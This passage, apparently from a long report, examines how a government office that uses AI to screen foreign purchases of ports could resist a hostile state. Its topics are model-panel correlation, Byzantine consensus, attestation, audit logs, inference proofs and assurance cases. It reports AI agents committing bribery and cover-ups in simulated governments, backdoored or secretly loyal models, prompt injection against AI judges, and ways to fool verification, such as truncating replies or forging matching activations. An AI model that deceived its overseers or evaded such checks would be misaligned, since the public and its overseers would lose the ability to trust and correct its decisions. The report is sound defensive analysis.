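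In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) built a panel of nine models from seven families. The models made judgments such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of *k* voters have an average correlation of *r*, the voters provide about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent voters. On the main test *r* was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent voters. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent voters.

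The panel of nine models got 72.0% of the main test right, while its best member alone got 71.8%. The best member beat the panel on the two other sentence tests. Requiring a unanimous answer wouldn't have solved the problem, because the models agreed on only 319 of 1,000 items. A person would have had to decide the other 68%, and about 9% of the unanimous answers were still wrong. People often disagree about the sentences in these tests, whereas whether a certificate is forged has a clearer right answer.

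The pattern is similar for legal questions, which are closer to a screening office's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so disagreement can be a useful reason to investigate a file even when the majority answer is unreliable.

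*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of models made AI judges more robust to prompt injection. This is plausible because a hidden instruction tuned to one model may fail on another. But in the competition described earlier, many of the attacks that succeeded against the most resistant model also worked on the others.

The measurements of shared errors all come from accidental mistakes. An attacker will look for files that fool every model at once, so the office should expect worse results against a hostile state than these averages suggest. If it uses several models anyway, it should at least avoid giving one developer most of the votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that read images, proposes one vote per model family, so that three versions of the same model can't outvote two unrelated ones.

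### Why one traitor in four is the limit

Computer scientists studied groups with treacherous members long before language models existed. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors. Three generals can't reliably agree if even one is a traitor. If the commander tells one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant claims that the commander told him to retreat, the first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is the traitor.

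In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why for computers on a network like the internet, where messages can be late. A group of *n* members must be able to decide after hearing from *n* − *f* of them, because the *f* traitors may stay silent. But the silent members may be honest ones whose messages are late, in which case *f* of the members who answered are traitors. The other *n* − 2*f* answers are honest and must outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*. Tolerating one traitor therefore takes four members.

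If the generals use unforgeable signatures, a traitor can no longer misreport what the commander said, and the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. The screening office can also avoid part of the problem by having ordinary software give every model the same file and count the votes. Then 2*f* + 1 models are enough, as long as the honest ones judge correctly, but that software becomes an obvious target.

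Four copies of one model don't meet the theorem's conditions. Its guarantee doesn't hold once more than *f* members fail, and a document that fools one copy will probably fool them all, so the number of failures can jump from zero to four. Castro and Liskov explicitly assume that failures are independent. To make this realistic under attack, they recommend that each computer run different software and have its own password and administrator. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) calls the assumption unsafe for language models that check one another's work, and notes that even different model families may share training sources.

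Agreement also doesn't make a decision correct. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method only ensures that all the honest members use the same input. If the front company sends four honest models the same forged certificate, they may all agree to approve the sale. For important inputs, the researchers recommend several separate sources, such as extra radars in a missile defence system. The screening office could similarly check the owner's identity with a register, a bank and an investigator, which would probably help more than having a fourth model read the certificate.

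Language models are also bad at reaching agreement by discussion. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked 15 honest agents, all running one small Llama model, to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. In theory such a group can tolerate seven traitors. In batches of ten trials, the agents agreed only 60 to 90% of the time with no traitor present, and between 0 and 80% of the time with two. Ordinary software that discarded the highest and lowest proposals raised agreement to between 90 and 100%. The traitors were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes, and the software might not have discarded proposals from a traitor that stayed within the honest range.

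In a similar game in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), a single traitor was enough to wreck agreement, mostly by preventing a decision rather than corrupting it. A hostile state could paralyse the office in the same way. The models should therefore vote separately, without discussing the case. This also prevents one model from persuading another, as happened with the vending machine's supervisor.

### Simulated governments

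Dividing powers among AI agents could have effects that tests of a single model would miss. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, 2026) looked for such effects by giving agents posts such as treasury, parliament and central bank in three imaginary governments. The "communist" one concentrated executive power, the "socialist" one had an elected parliament and a planning commission, and the "federal" one separated the branches as the United States does. The agents could make deals and send messages, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, searched the transcripts for abuses such as bribery and cover-ups.

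Each combination of model and government ran 8 to 12 times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the judging model found at least one abuse that met its threshold.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
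| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that government structure mattered more than the choice of model, except where a model failed nearly every time. This holds for the first two models, whose rates moved by 57.5 and 70 percentage points when the structure changed. Switching between those two models under the same structure moved the rate by 5 to 47.5 points. Across all six models, however, average rates range from 43% to 100% by model, but only from 68% to 89% by structure. A ministry choosing among these six would therefore gain more from its choice of model than from its choice of structure.

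The models that failed every time were small, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is surely more capable, had the lowest average. These results count against the paper's suggestion that capable models can overwhelm any structure.

The governments differed in many ways at once, so the comparison can't show whether separated powers make AI governments more corrupt. For example, the federal version had 28 agents and the socialist one 23, and more agents may produce more text in which the judging model can find an abuse. The judging model also made mistakes. When it was checked against human readers on 200 passages, 82% of its accusations were right and it found 74% of the corrupt passages.

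These simulations test corruption that arises among the agents inside a government. They included no foreign state that forged papers, hid instructions or bribed anyone. They are mainly a reason to test the screening office as a whole before it opens, since the same model behaved very differently in different structures.

### Does a human signature help?

People who review a model's decisions often adopt its errors, so human approval is not a fully independent check, even though a human doesn't share the model's weights. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right only about 20% of the time when the suggestion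 was wrong.

Front companies are also rare, which makes them easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Officials who have approved two hundred honest buyers in a row may well stop expecting a bad one too, although the same percentages won't apply because reading a port file is slower and more thoughtful than scanning an image.

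Heavy workloads can reduce approval to a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is right, the doctors signed the rejections while using almost no judgement of their own.

A hostile state can also try to persuade the reviewers directly. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and raised almost three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. The people being persuaded weren't officials with a case file and a legal duty, so the study doesn't show how often an AI could talk a reviewer into approving a port sale. But it suggests that a foreign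 intelligence service could carry on a patient, convincing correspondence with every reviewer at little expense, posing as a lawyer, a journalist or a colleague. If someone has corrupted the office's own model, the draft decision it gives reviewers is also an attempt to persuade them.

Reviewers would be more independent if they read the evidence and recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Two reviewers could do this separately, communicating with the applicant only in writing and on the record. The office could keep their names secret until the decision, and include enough invented bad files that reviewers are not surprised to find one. If 20 large purchases arrive each month and each reviewer needs three days per file, two independent reviews of each purchase take 120 working days a month, or about six full-time staff.

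Having people review every sale is practical for ports and power stations, but a tax office with millions of cases would have to reserve human review for the largest decisions and a random sample. Reviewers will also disagree, so similar buyers may get different answers. Some inconsistency is unavoidable in a check that doesn't fail in the same way every time, but the appeal body can correct the worst of it.

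### Estonia's backup state

If the office discovers that someone has corrupted its model, it has to keep working without the model. Estonia has long prepared for such a loss. Cyberattacks in 2007, which its authorities later linked to Russia, disrupted public and commercial services for 22 days, according to UA.News' *Estonia prepares public services to operate abroad in case of occupation*. The attacks brought down 58 websites at once, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks, but no information was lost, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Estonia had to cut itself off from the internet, which made its government services temporarily unavailable from abroad, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of innovation in government.

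Estonia's best-known response is its *data embassy*, a set of servers in Luxembourg that hold copies of records such as the population and land registers. Estonia controls the servers, and they have the same immunity as a physical embassy, according to e-Estonia's *data embassy*. Allan Allmere, the official who led the project, says in Antena 3's *Politico: Țara care trăiește pe un hard-disk* that nobody can delete the copies remotely, even if someone holds a gun to his head. This limits what a captured official can do without relying on the official's courage.

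Copies alone don't keep a service running. ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care* reported that Estonia's data embassy, then about to open in 2018, would hold only backups at first, and that auditors had found the state lacked a detailed risk analysis and a plan for what came next. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017) describes tests in which engineers moved critical services to another location in the cloud and back. 24hod.sk's *Aj keby Rusko obsadilo celú krajinu, digitálny štát má fungovať ďalej* (2026) reports that Estonia is now preparing to run its key services from abroad, even if an invader destroys its data centres or occupies the country.

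When the National Audit Office of Estonia examined how essential services would manage during a data outage, it found that the ministry had not always made the improvements that exercises had shown to be necessary, or documented its analysis of the results. An office that practises for emergencies should therefore publish a deadline for fixing each problem an exercise reveals, and someone outside the office should check that the deadline was met.

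Estonia's arrangements mainly protect the availability of its services and stop an attacker from destroying records. They would help less against a corrupted AI, because a backup would also copy any backdoor or secretly altered rule. The screening office would need dated copies of its model, prompt and criteria that nobody can alter or delete. Investigators could then go back to the last version they trust and re-examine every approval since. If the corruption happened in training, no earlier copy of that model is safe, and the office would have to use a different model or people instead.

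Returning work to people gets harder the longer an institution relies on software. Siim Sikkut, the Estonian government's information technology adviser, told Euronews (2017) that the country's digital society had become too sophisticated to go back to paper. This is easier for a screening office, which handles few cases and can let each wait a few weeks. But its staff will lose the skill of investigating a buyer if they only sign drafts.

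Staff could decide one in ten ordinary cases, chosen at random, without help from the AI. Twice a year, the office could also switch the AI off without warning and run for two weeks on human staff, with printed contact lists and the legal power to extend deadlines. During the drill, the office would measure how long decisions took and whether investigators caught false files planted among the real ones. Buyers would wait longer during those weeks, and the office would have to pay for staff it doesn't need on a normal day. If the office can't get through the drill, it should give the AI fewer decisions until it can.

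## How can outsiders verify that the approved AI made the decisions?

Suppose the screening office approves the port sale and a rival bidder suspects tampering. Somebody may have swapped the model, edited the file it read or changed its answer, in which case the approved AI never made this decision. Alternatively, the approved AI may have made the decision but got it wrong because of a backdoor or a forged certificate. Cryptography and secure hardware can do a lot to show whether someone swapped the model, but they can do little if the approved model ran correctly and was deceived.

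Commercial customers already have to worry about swapped models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't statistically match those from the developer's original weights. The most likely motive is saving money, since a compressed model costs less to run. Much of the research on checking models comes from this problem, so it assumes the cheater wants to save computing time. But a foreign state would be willing to pay for the full computation and then change one word of the output.

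### A signed fingerprint

A cryptographic *hash* can reveal whether a model's weights have been swapped. It turns a file of any size into a short code, typically 64 characters long, that serves as the file's digital fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same fingerprint. Auditors who have approved a model can sign its fingerprint and publish it without revealing the weights.

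Someone other than the office under suspicion has to supply the fingerprint. Ticong sets the same condition for commercial customers in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. The fingerprint also has to cover more than the weights, because a server can place hidden text ahead of the user's, as Solberg (2026) warns in *Sable*, a system for proving what a model computed. An office that ran the approved weights with one extra line in the system prompt would match the published fingerprint and could still approve the port. The auditors should sign a list that includes the system prompt, the settings for choosing words and the software that runs the tools.

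### What secure hardware can attest

A published fingerprint doesn't show which file the office's computers actually ran. *Attestation* is cryptographic evidence of which software and model a machine is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on Intel and Nvidia hardware:

1. The main processor loads the office's software into an encrypted area of memory, which even the machine's operating system can't read or alter.
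2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it. The signature traces back to a key held by the chip maker.
3. The graphics processor, which does most of the model's work, produces its own signed report. It releases the keys for the encrypted session only after the whole chain of signatures checks out.
4. An outsider compares the reported fingerprints with the approved ones and verifies the signatures.

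The software in step 1 must also check the fingerprint of the weights before using them, or the report will cover the program but not the model. Because the hardware measures the software at launch, the report may not change if an attacker exploits a bug later.

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks on this kind of hardware, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both insert a small device between a computer's memory modules and their sockets. The chips always encrypt identical data at the same memory address in the same way, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeats and gradually work out secrets. Only a change to the hardware can fix this. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract the key that an Intel machine uses to prove that it is genuine, and whoever has that key can forge reports. The same paper shows that software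 alone can extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips.

*TEE Anchor* points out that the memory attacks need physical access, so machines in a closely guarded data centre resist them better. Those guards offer more assurance to a company renting machines from a cloud provider than to people checking a public office, because the office may employ the guards, and a foreign service may need to recruit only one technician. Some designs do not try to stop physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), which attests to properties of large models, treats them as out of scope, including swapped graphics processors.

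Attestation also depends on the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that it moves trust to the maker's keys and to the chip's built-in software and resistance to eavesdropping. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so a government that fears American pressure shouldn't rely on their signatures alone. Even for an American ally, attestation works best as one check among several. It makes swapping out the approved AI harder and forces the attacker to get at the hardware, which ordinary security staff have some chance of noticing.

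### A log that reveals later changes

The office also needs a record that nobody can change without detection. For each case, the log would hold the fingerprints of the buyer's file, the model and the prompt, as well as the decision and the time. Each entry would also include the fingerprint of the entry before it. If an administrator changed an old refusal to an approval, that entry's fingerprint would change, and so would the fingerprints of all later entries.

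An administrator could still alter the log and recompute the whole chain, so the office has to publish the newest fingerprint every day. Once courts, newspapers and opposition parties hold copies of these fingerprints, a rewritten log will no longer match them. These groups should also compare their copies, in case the office shows different logs to different people.

The log can remain confidential. The office fingerprints each of the day's entries, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint is left. To prove that a decision is among 100,000 entries, it needs to reveal only about 17 other fingerprints (2¹⁷ is 131,072). It should add a random number to each entry before fingerprinting it, because otherwise anyone could fingerprint the word "approved" and look for a match.

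Web browsers already rely on logs like this. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites, and issued themselves a false certificate for Google. Somebody then used it to spy on people in Iran. Major browsers now require certificates to appear in public logs, where website owners can spot any they never requested.

Outsiders can't use a log to detect entries that were false from the start or that the office never made. Song makes a similar point about signed receipts from AI companies, which are only statements by the party that customers want to check. Two rules would help the screening office. A separate system should give every buyer a receipt with the fingerprint of the buyer's file on the day of application, so that nobody can swap the file later. The authority that registers port ownership should refuse any permit without a matching log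 entry. Ordinary software can check every permit for a match at almost no cost.

### Running the decision again

An auditor who has the weights can run the model on the same input and check whether it reaches the same decision. The screening office's agent also reads registers and web pages, which change, so the office must store each page as the agent read it. It must also record the *seed*, the number that determines the model's random choices among likely next words.

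Even then the two runs may differ. *LLM-42* (2026) traces this to how computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A server that handles several cases at once may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. The differences are tiny, but they can change a word, and as Solberg notes, a single changed word affects every word after it.

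Engineers can remove these differences by fixing the order of the arithmetic. LLM-42 lets the model write quickly in the usual way, recomputes the text in a consistent way, and goes back to the point where the two disagree. It releases words only after this check. An office that decides a few hundred cases a day can easily accept the delay.

Other methods tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) reruns the model with the same seed and measures how far the words differ from those the auditor's copy would have chosen. Within 300 tokens, it could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. *TOPLOC* has the server store a summary of the model's internal values, using only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

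A matching summary of internal values still doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that a cheat can write any text, run the model over it to compute the matching values, and pass the check. A corrupt official could forge an approval of the port sale this way. Rerunning the model with a recorded seed leaves much less room for this, because the model has to choose the same words itself. The official must not be able to choose the seed, though, or they could try thousands until one produced an approval.

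Tolerating small differences is also a problem when the outcome depends on one word. An auditor can overlook a few changed words in the reasoning, but the decision itself should match exactly. If rounding alone can switch the approved model's answer between "approve" and "refuse", the case is too close for the model to decide, and a person should take over.

Reruns can also reduce the dependence on chip makers, since auditors can use hardware from a different company. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that needs no chips that both sides trust. Ordinary fast hardware does the heavy computing, and a few very simple devices handle the security-critical jobs. But the design needs guards and inspectors to make sure the devices are wired correctly.

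### Proofs that keep the model secret

If a supplier won't share its model's weights, auditors can't rerun the model. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the supplier show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the weights.

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a supplier claims that multiplying table *A* by table *B* gives table *C*, where each table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Redoing the calculation the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes only 75 million. If any entry in *C* is wrong, the test almost certainly fails, as long as the supplier couldn't predict *r*.

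Proof systems extend this idea to every step of the model. The supplier first commits to its weights by publishing a fingerprint of them, so it can't switch to others later. Random challenges then test the steps, and the supplier masks the numbers it sends so that they reveal nothing about the weights. The checker doesn't need to be present, because the software can derive each challenge from a fingerprint of everything the supplier has already sent.

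These proofs used to be impractical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at over six minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can handle a model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, another system, VerInf, had needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. The table takes FlashProve's speed from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and the figures for Sable from Solberg.

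| System | Model | Text in each proof | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches | 17 seconds | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only a rough guide. Proving still takes far more computing time than running the model. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary software needs to process the same text, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as much computing time as its own serving software. But a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents, which is negligible for a government decision such as the sale of a port.

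Document length is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, which is shorter than many ownership certificates with their annexes. Sable has proved 16,384 tokens, or perhaps 12,000 words, in under seven minutes, but a port buyer's file could easily be longer.

The office would also have to change the model it runs. Both systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary rounding isn't predictable enough. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies written by conventional software matched FlashProve's whole-number version at every position. An honest office that ran the ordinary model would therefore fail an exact check. The whole-number version is slightly worse than the ordinary model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original.

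A proof may not cover the AI's whole reply. FlashProve can check every token the model generates, but its main benchmark checked only one per request. Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, says that a reply cut short passes FlashProve's check as a shorter reply. If so, someone could cut "approval on condition that an independent company operates the cranes" to "approval", and it would still pass. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have.

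Sable doesn't hide the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct them all, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. A checker must also see the model's whole input, including the system prompt. A buyer that was refused couldn't check the decision without learning the office's secret instructions for spotting fraud, and a rival bidder would have to see the buyer's trade secrets to check it. In principle, a proof could hide the file as well and reveal only the fingerprint already in the log. Until such a proof works for long files, vetted auditors will have to check the decisions.

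Some researchers reduce the work of proving a computation by checking only a random part of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this for a model with 70 billion weights, in a single run. Song's FlashProve-Next, the work of one independent researcher, aims to produce proofs for the replies of ordinary commercial services without changing how they run. At its standard settings, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. Song accepts this because a provider that used a cheaper model for that many words would save less than half its costs. The settings make little sense for a public office, where someone could give a hostile state the port by changing "refuse" to "approve", even though the change saves nothing on computing.

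### What elections can teach

Election officials have dealt with untrustworthy software for decades. In 2006 the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a standard called *software independence*. A voting system meets it if an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper ballots make this possible because voters can check their own marks, and a later fault in the counting machine can't change them.

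The ballots are useful only if somebody checks them. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence for the reported winner. If they don't find it, they count every ballot by hand. Suppose the machines report that a candidate won by 55% to 45%. The auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (0.55 ÷ 0.5) each time they draw a ballot for the reported winner, and by 0.9 (0.45 ÷ 0.5) each time they draw one for the loser. When the number reaches 20, they accept the result.

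If the candidate hadn't won, the number would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting that high. If the reported result is accurate, the audit checks about 600 ballots on average, even when millions of people have voted. Colorado has audited elections statewide this way since 2017. Officials there roll dice in public to choose the ballots, so nobody tampering with ballots can know beforehand which ones will be checked.

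In an audit of the AI's decisions, the closest thing to a paper ballot is the evidence as it stood before the model read it. That would include the buyer's original file, the signed replies from company registers and the saved web pages. A printout of the AI's decision is more like the total from a voting machine, since it comes from the software that the audit is supposed to check. A body outside the office, such as a court registry, could keep a sealed copy of this evidence.

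In the recount, people who haven't seen the AI's answer would then make a fresh decision from the sealed file. Rerunning the approved model wouldn't meet Rivest and Wack's standard, because a backdoored model would approve the front company every time. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness.

The comparison with elections is imperfect because two careful investigators may disagree about who controls a company, while two officials will nearly always read a ballot the same way. A disagreement should therefore prompt a closer look, not automatically reverse the decision. Sealed papers can also be forged, just as an accurate recount includes the votes of people who believed a lie.

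### How many decisions to check

The screening office decides each case separately, so an attacker may need to change only one decision, whereas changing an election's result usually requires changing many votes.

Suppose a large public body makes 100,000 decisions a year and auditors check 299 at random. If someone has altered 1% of the decisions, the auditors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹). If someone has altered a single decision, the chance is only about 0.3% (299 ÷ 100,000). The figures in the table hold only if the auditors recognise every altered decision they check.

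| Altered decisions | Chance that 299 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

Random checks are a good defence against a bias that affects a whole class of buyers, but they are nearly useless against one carefully chosen fraud.

Auditors with the weights could rerun all 100,000 decisions, not just a random sample, for roughly double the computing bill, because running the model again costs about as much as running it the first time. This should catch even a single decision that someone altered after the model made it. Only the human recounts need sampling. At one working day per file, 299 recounts would occupy fewer than two full-time investigators for a year, while recounting all 100,000 would take about 450.

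Outside investigators should individually recheck every hard-to-reverse decision that a foreign state would find worth manipulating on its own, and finish before the permit takes effect. For the screening office, this means every approved sale of a port or power station. They should also check every change to the criteria, the model or the prompt, and every case in which an official overrules the AI or a rerun gives a different answer. A body that renews parking permits can leave almost everything else to automatic reruns and checks of a random sample.

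## How can anyone show that it would withstand a state's attack?

Nobody can list every attack a hostile state might try, so nobody can prove that the screening office would survive them all. A minister still has to decide whether the office may open, and needs more than a list of its defences to do so. The minister can base the decision on an *assurance case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is secure enough for a stated use.

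The method comes from industries in which mistakes can kill people. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain began requiring offshore platform operators to submit a safety case, which is an assurance case about accidents. Some AI developers now write safety cases for their models.

### An assurance case for the screening office

An assurance case starts with one main claim, divides it into supporting claims small enough to check, and gives evidence for each. A good case also lists its *defeaters*, the doubts that would break the argument if true.

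A useful main claim names the attacker, the harm and the period it covers. "Nobody can manipulate the office" is too broad to defend, because a single counterexample refutes it. The office might instead claim that, for the next three months, a hostile state can't gain lasting control of a port or power station by deceiving or corrupting the AI. This claim doesn't cover a state that also recruits the human investigators, which would need a separate case.

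| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt most likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't issue a permit on its own | Public code of the permit software, failed attacks on it, a log entry for every permit | One administrator can change both the software and the log |
| Investigators who haven't seen the AI's answer check every buyer it approves | Sealed files, time records, the share of planted false files they catch | A real intelligence operation is harder to spot than the planted files |
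| The AI and the investigators don't rely on the same false information | A list of the independent sources behind each decision | A real company with a hired owner has genuine papers everywhere |
| Nobody can loosen the criteria unnoticed | Outside approval of every change, old cases rerun under the new wording | A change that looks technical has a large effect |
| A court can cancel a wrongful sale before the buyer controls the port's systems | Transfer of control in stages, a timed rehearsal | Nobody discovers the deception in time |

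The table has no claim that the model is free of backdoors and secret loyalties. The office couldn't support one, because auditors rarely find a hidden loyalty unless they already know whom it serves. The main claim therefore has to hold even if the model is corrupt.

The most serious doubt concerns the hired owner. If the company is real and its papers are genuine, the investigators may be fooled along with the AI, and then nobody will ask a court to cancel the sale. That would defeat three of the five supporting claims, so an honest author would have to admit that the case fails against a patient state with a good front company.

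The office would do better to change the system than to narrow the main claim to exclude such companies, because they are the attackers it most needs to stop. For example, the law could make an independent domestic operator a permanent condition of every foreign purchase. The author could then claim that even a wrongly approved buyer can't control the port's systems, and would need evidence that the operator is independent.

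Authors can also dismiss doubts too easily. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, listing its severity, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for including it. Anyone who later dismisses the doubt also records why, so that a reviewer can check their reasons.

### Does the person who signs it understand it?

A minister can approve an assurance case without understanding it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only about a year old. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident for the government, concluded that people had treated the safety case as paperwork because they already assumed the aircraft was safe. He also found that the independent adviser had approved the manufacturer's reports without reading them.

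AI could make this worse, because a model can write a convincing case that no human fully understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that decision-makers should show that they understand what they are approving. Decision-makers should be able to follow the reasoning, explain it in plain words, predict what would change it, challenge it and say how to revise it. For example, a minister should be able to say what happens to the main claim if a hostile state controls the register that certified the buyer.

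The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. A minister doesn't need to know how a digital signature works, but should be able to say who checked the signatures and why that person deserves trust.

A team of four tried out the method over 12 weeks by role-playing an imaginary robotics company that wanted to write software with Google's Gemini 2.5. They started from a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model couldn't scheme well enough to cause severe harm inside Google. The argument relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, but the imaginary company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. A developer's safety case may likewise depend on staff and monitoring that a government buying the model doesn't have.

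The team listed 18 doubts about its own case and had resolved almost none of them by the end. One was that the company's safeguards might share a weakness, which is also the main problem with the screening office's case. The team eventually moved from asking whether to deploy the model to asking whether to pay for better controls and more evidence.

The trial doesn't show how well real decision-makers understand the cases they approve. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet. Bloomfield had also developed the original method. Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built, which suggests that a busy minister would have more gaps.

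A hostile state could also attack the assurance case. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI agent inside an organisation could manipulate the case, make it too complex to follow, influence its reviewers or create pressure to approve it. A bribed official or contractor could do the same. The office's AI should therefore not write the case for its own approval. Any part that another AI drafts needs a human author who can defend it without help.

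An author can easily mislead a reviewer with numbers. *Defeater Cards* notes that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. Suppose the author gives each of five safeguards a 10% chance of failing and multiplies these to get a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five fail. If all five rely on a company register that gives false information about 2% of buyers, the true chance is at least 2%, which is 2,000 times higher.

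Before the minister signs, an outside reviewer could give the minister a version of the case with a serious flaw added and see whether the minister notices. Barrett and colleagues suggest a similar test. The reviewer's test would take an afternoon, and a minister who missed the flaw would have a good reason to delay the opening.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose testers give the AI 3,000 false applications, chosen at random from a large collection, and it rejects them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the AI wrongly approves at most about one false application in 1,000.

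The same formula also gives an attacker's chance of success. If the failure rate is 0.1%, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). A state can make those tries on a private copy of the system. To be 95% confident that an attacker has no more than a 5% chance of success, testers need about 58 clean tests for every try the attacker can make, or about 175,000 tests for 3,000 tries.

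Even 175,000 tests wouldn't be enough against an attacker who searches for weaknesses. The calculation assumes the attacker draws files at random from the same collection as the testers, but a real attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt. If only one wording in a billion fools the model, random tests will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who has the model's weights may be able to compute it.

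The tests also have to be independent of one another. If the testers made their 3,000 files by changing the names and dates on one forged certificate, the result shows mainly that the AI recognises that forgery.

Testing the human investigators is much slower. At three days per file, 3,000 tests would take one person 9,000 working days, or about 40 years. Planting 20 files is more realistic, but investigators who caught all 20 might still miss up to 14% of such files, again with 95% confidence.

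Random tests are still good for measuring ordinary mistakes and noticing when an update has made the AI worse. The office also needs people to attack the AI deliberately, to learn how it fares against an adversary.

### Red teams with a state's budget

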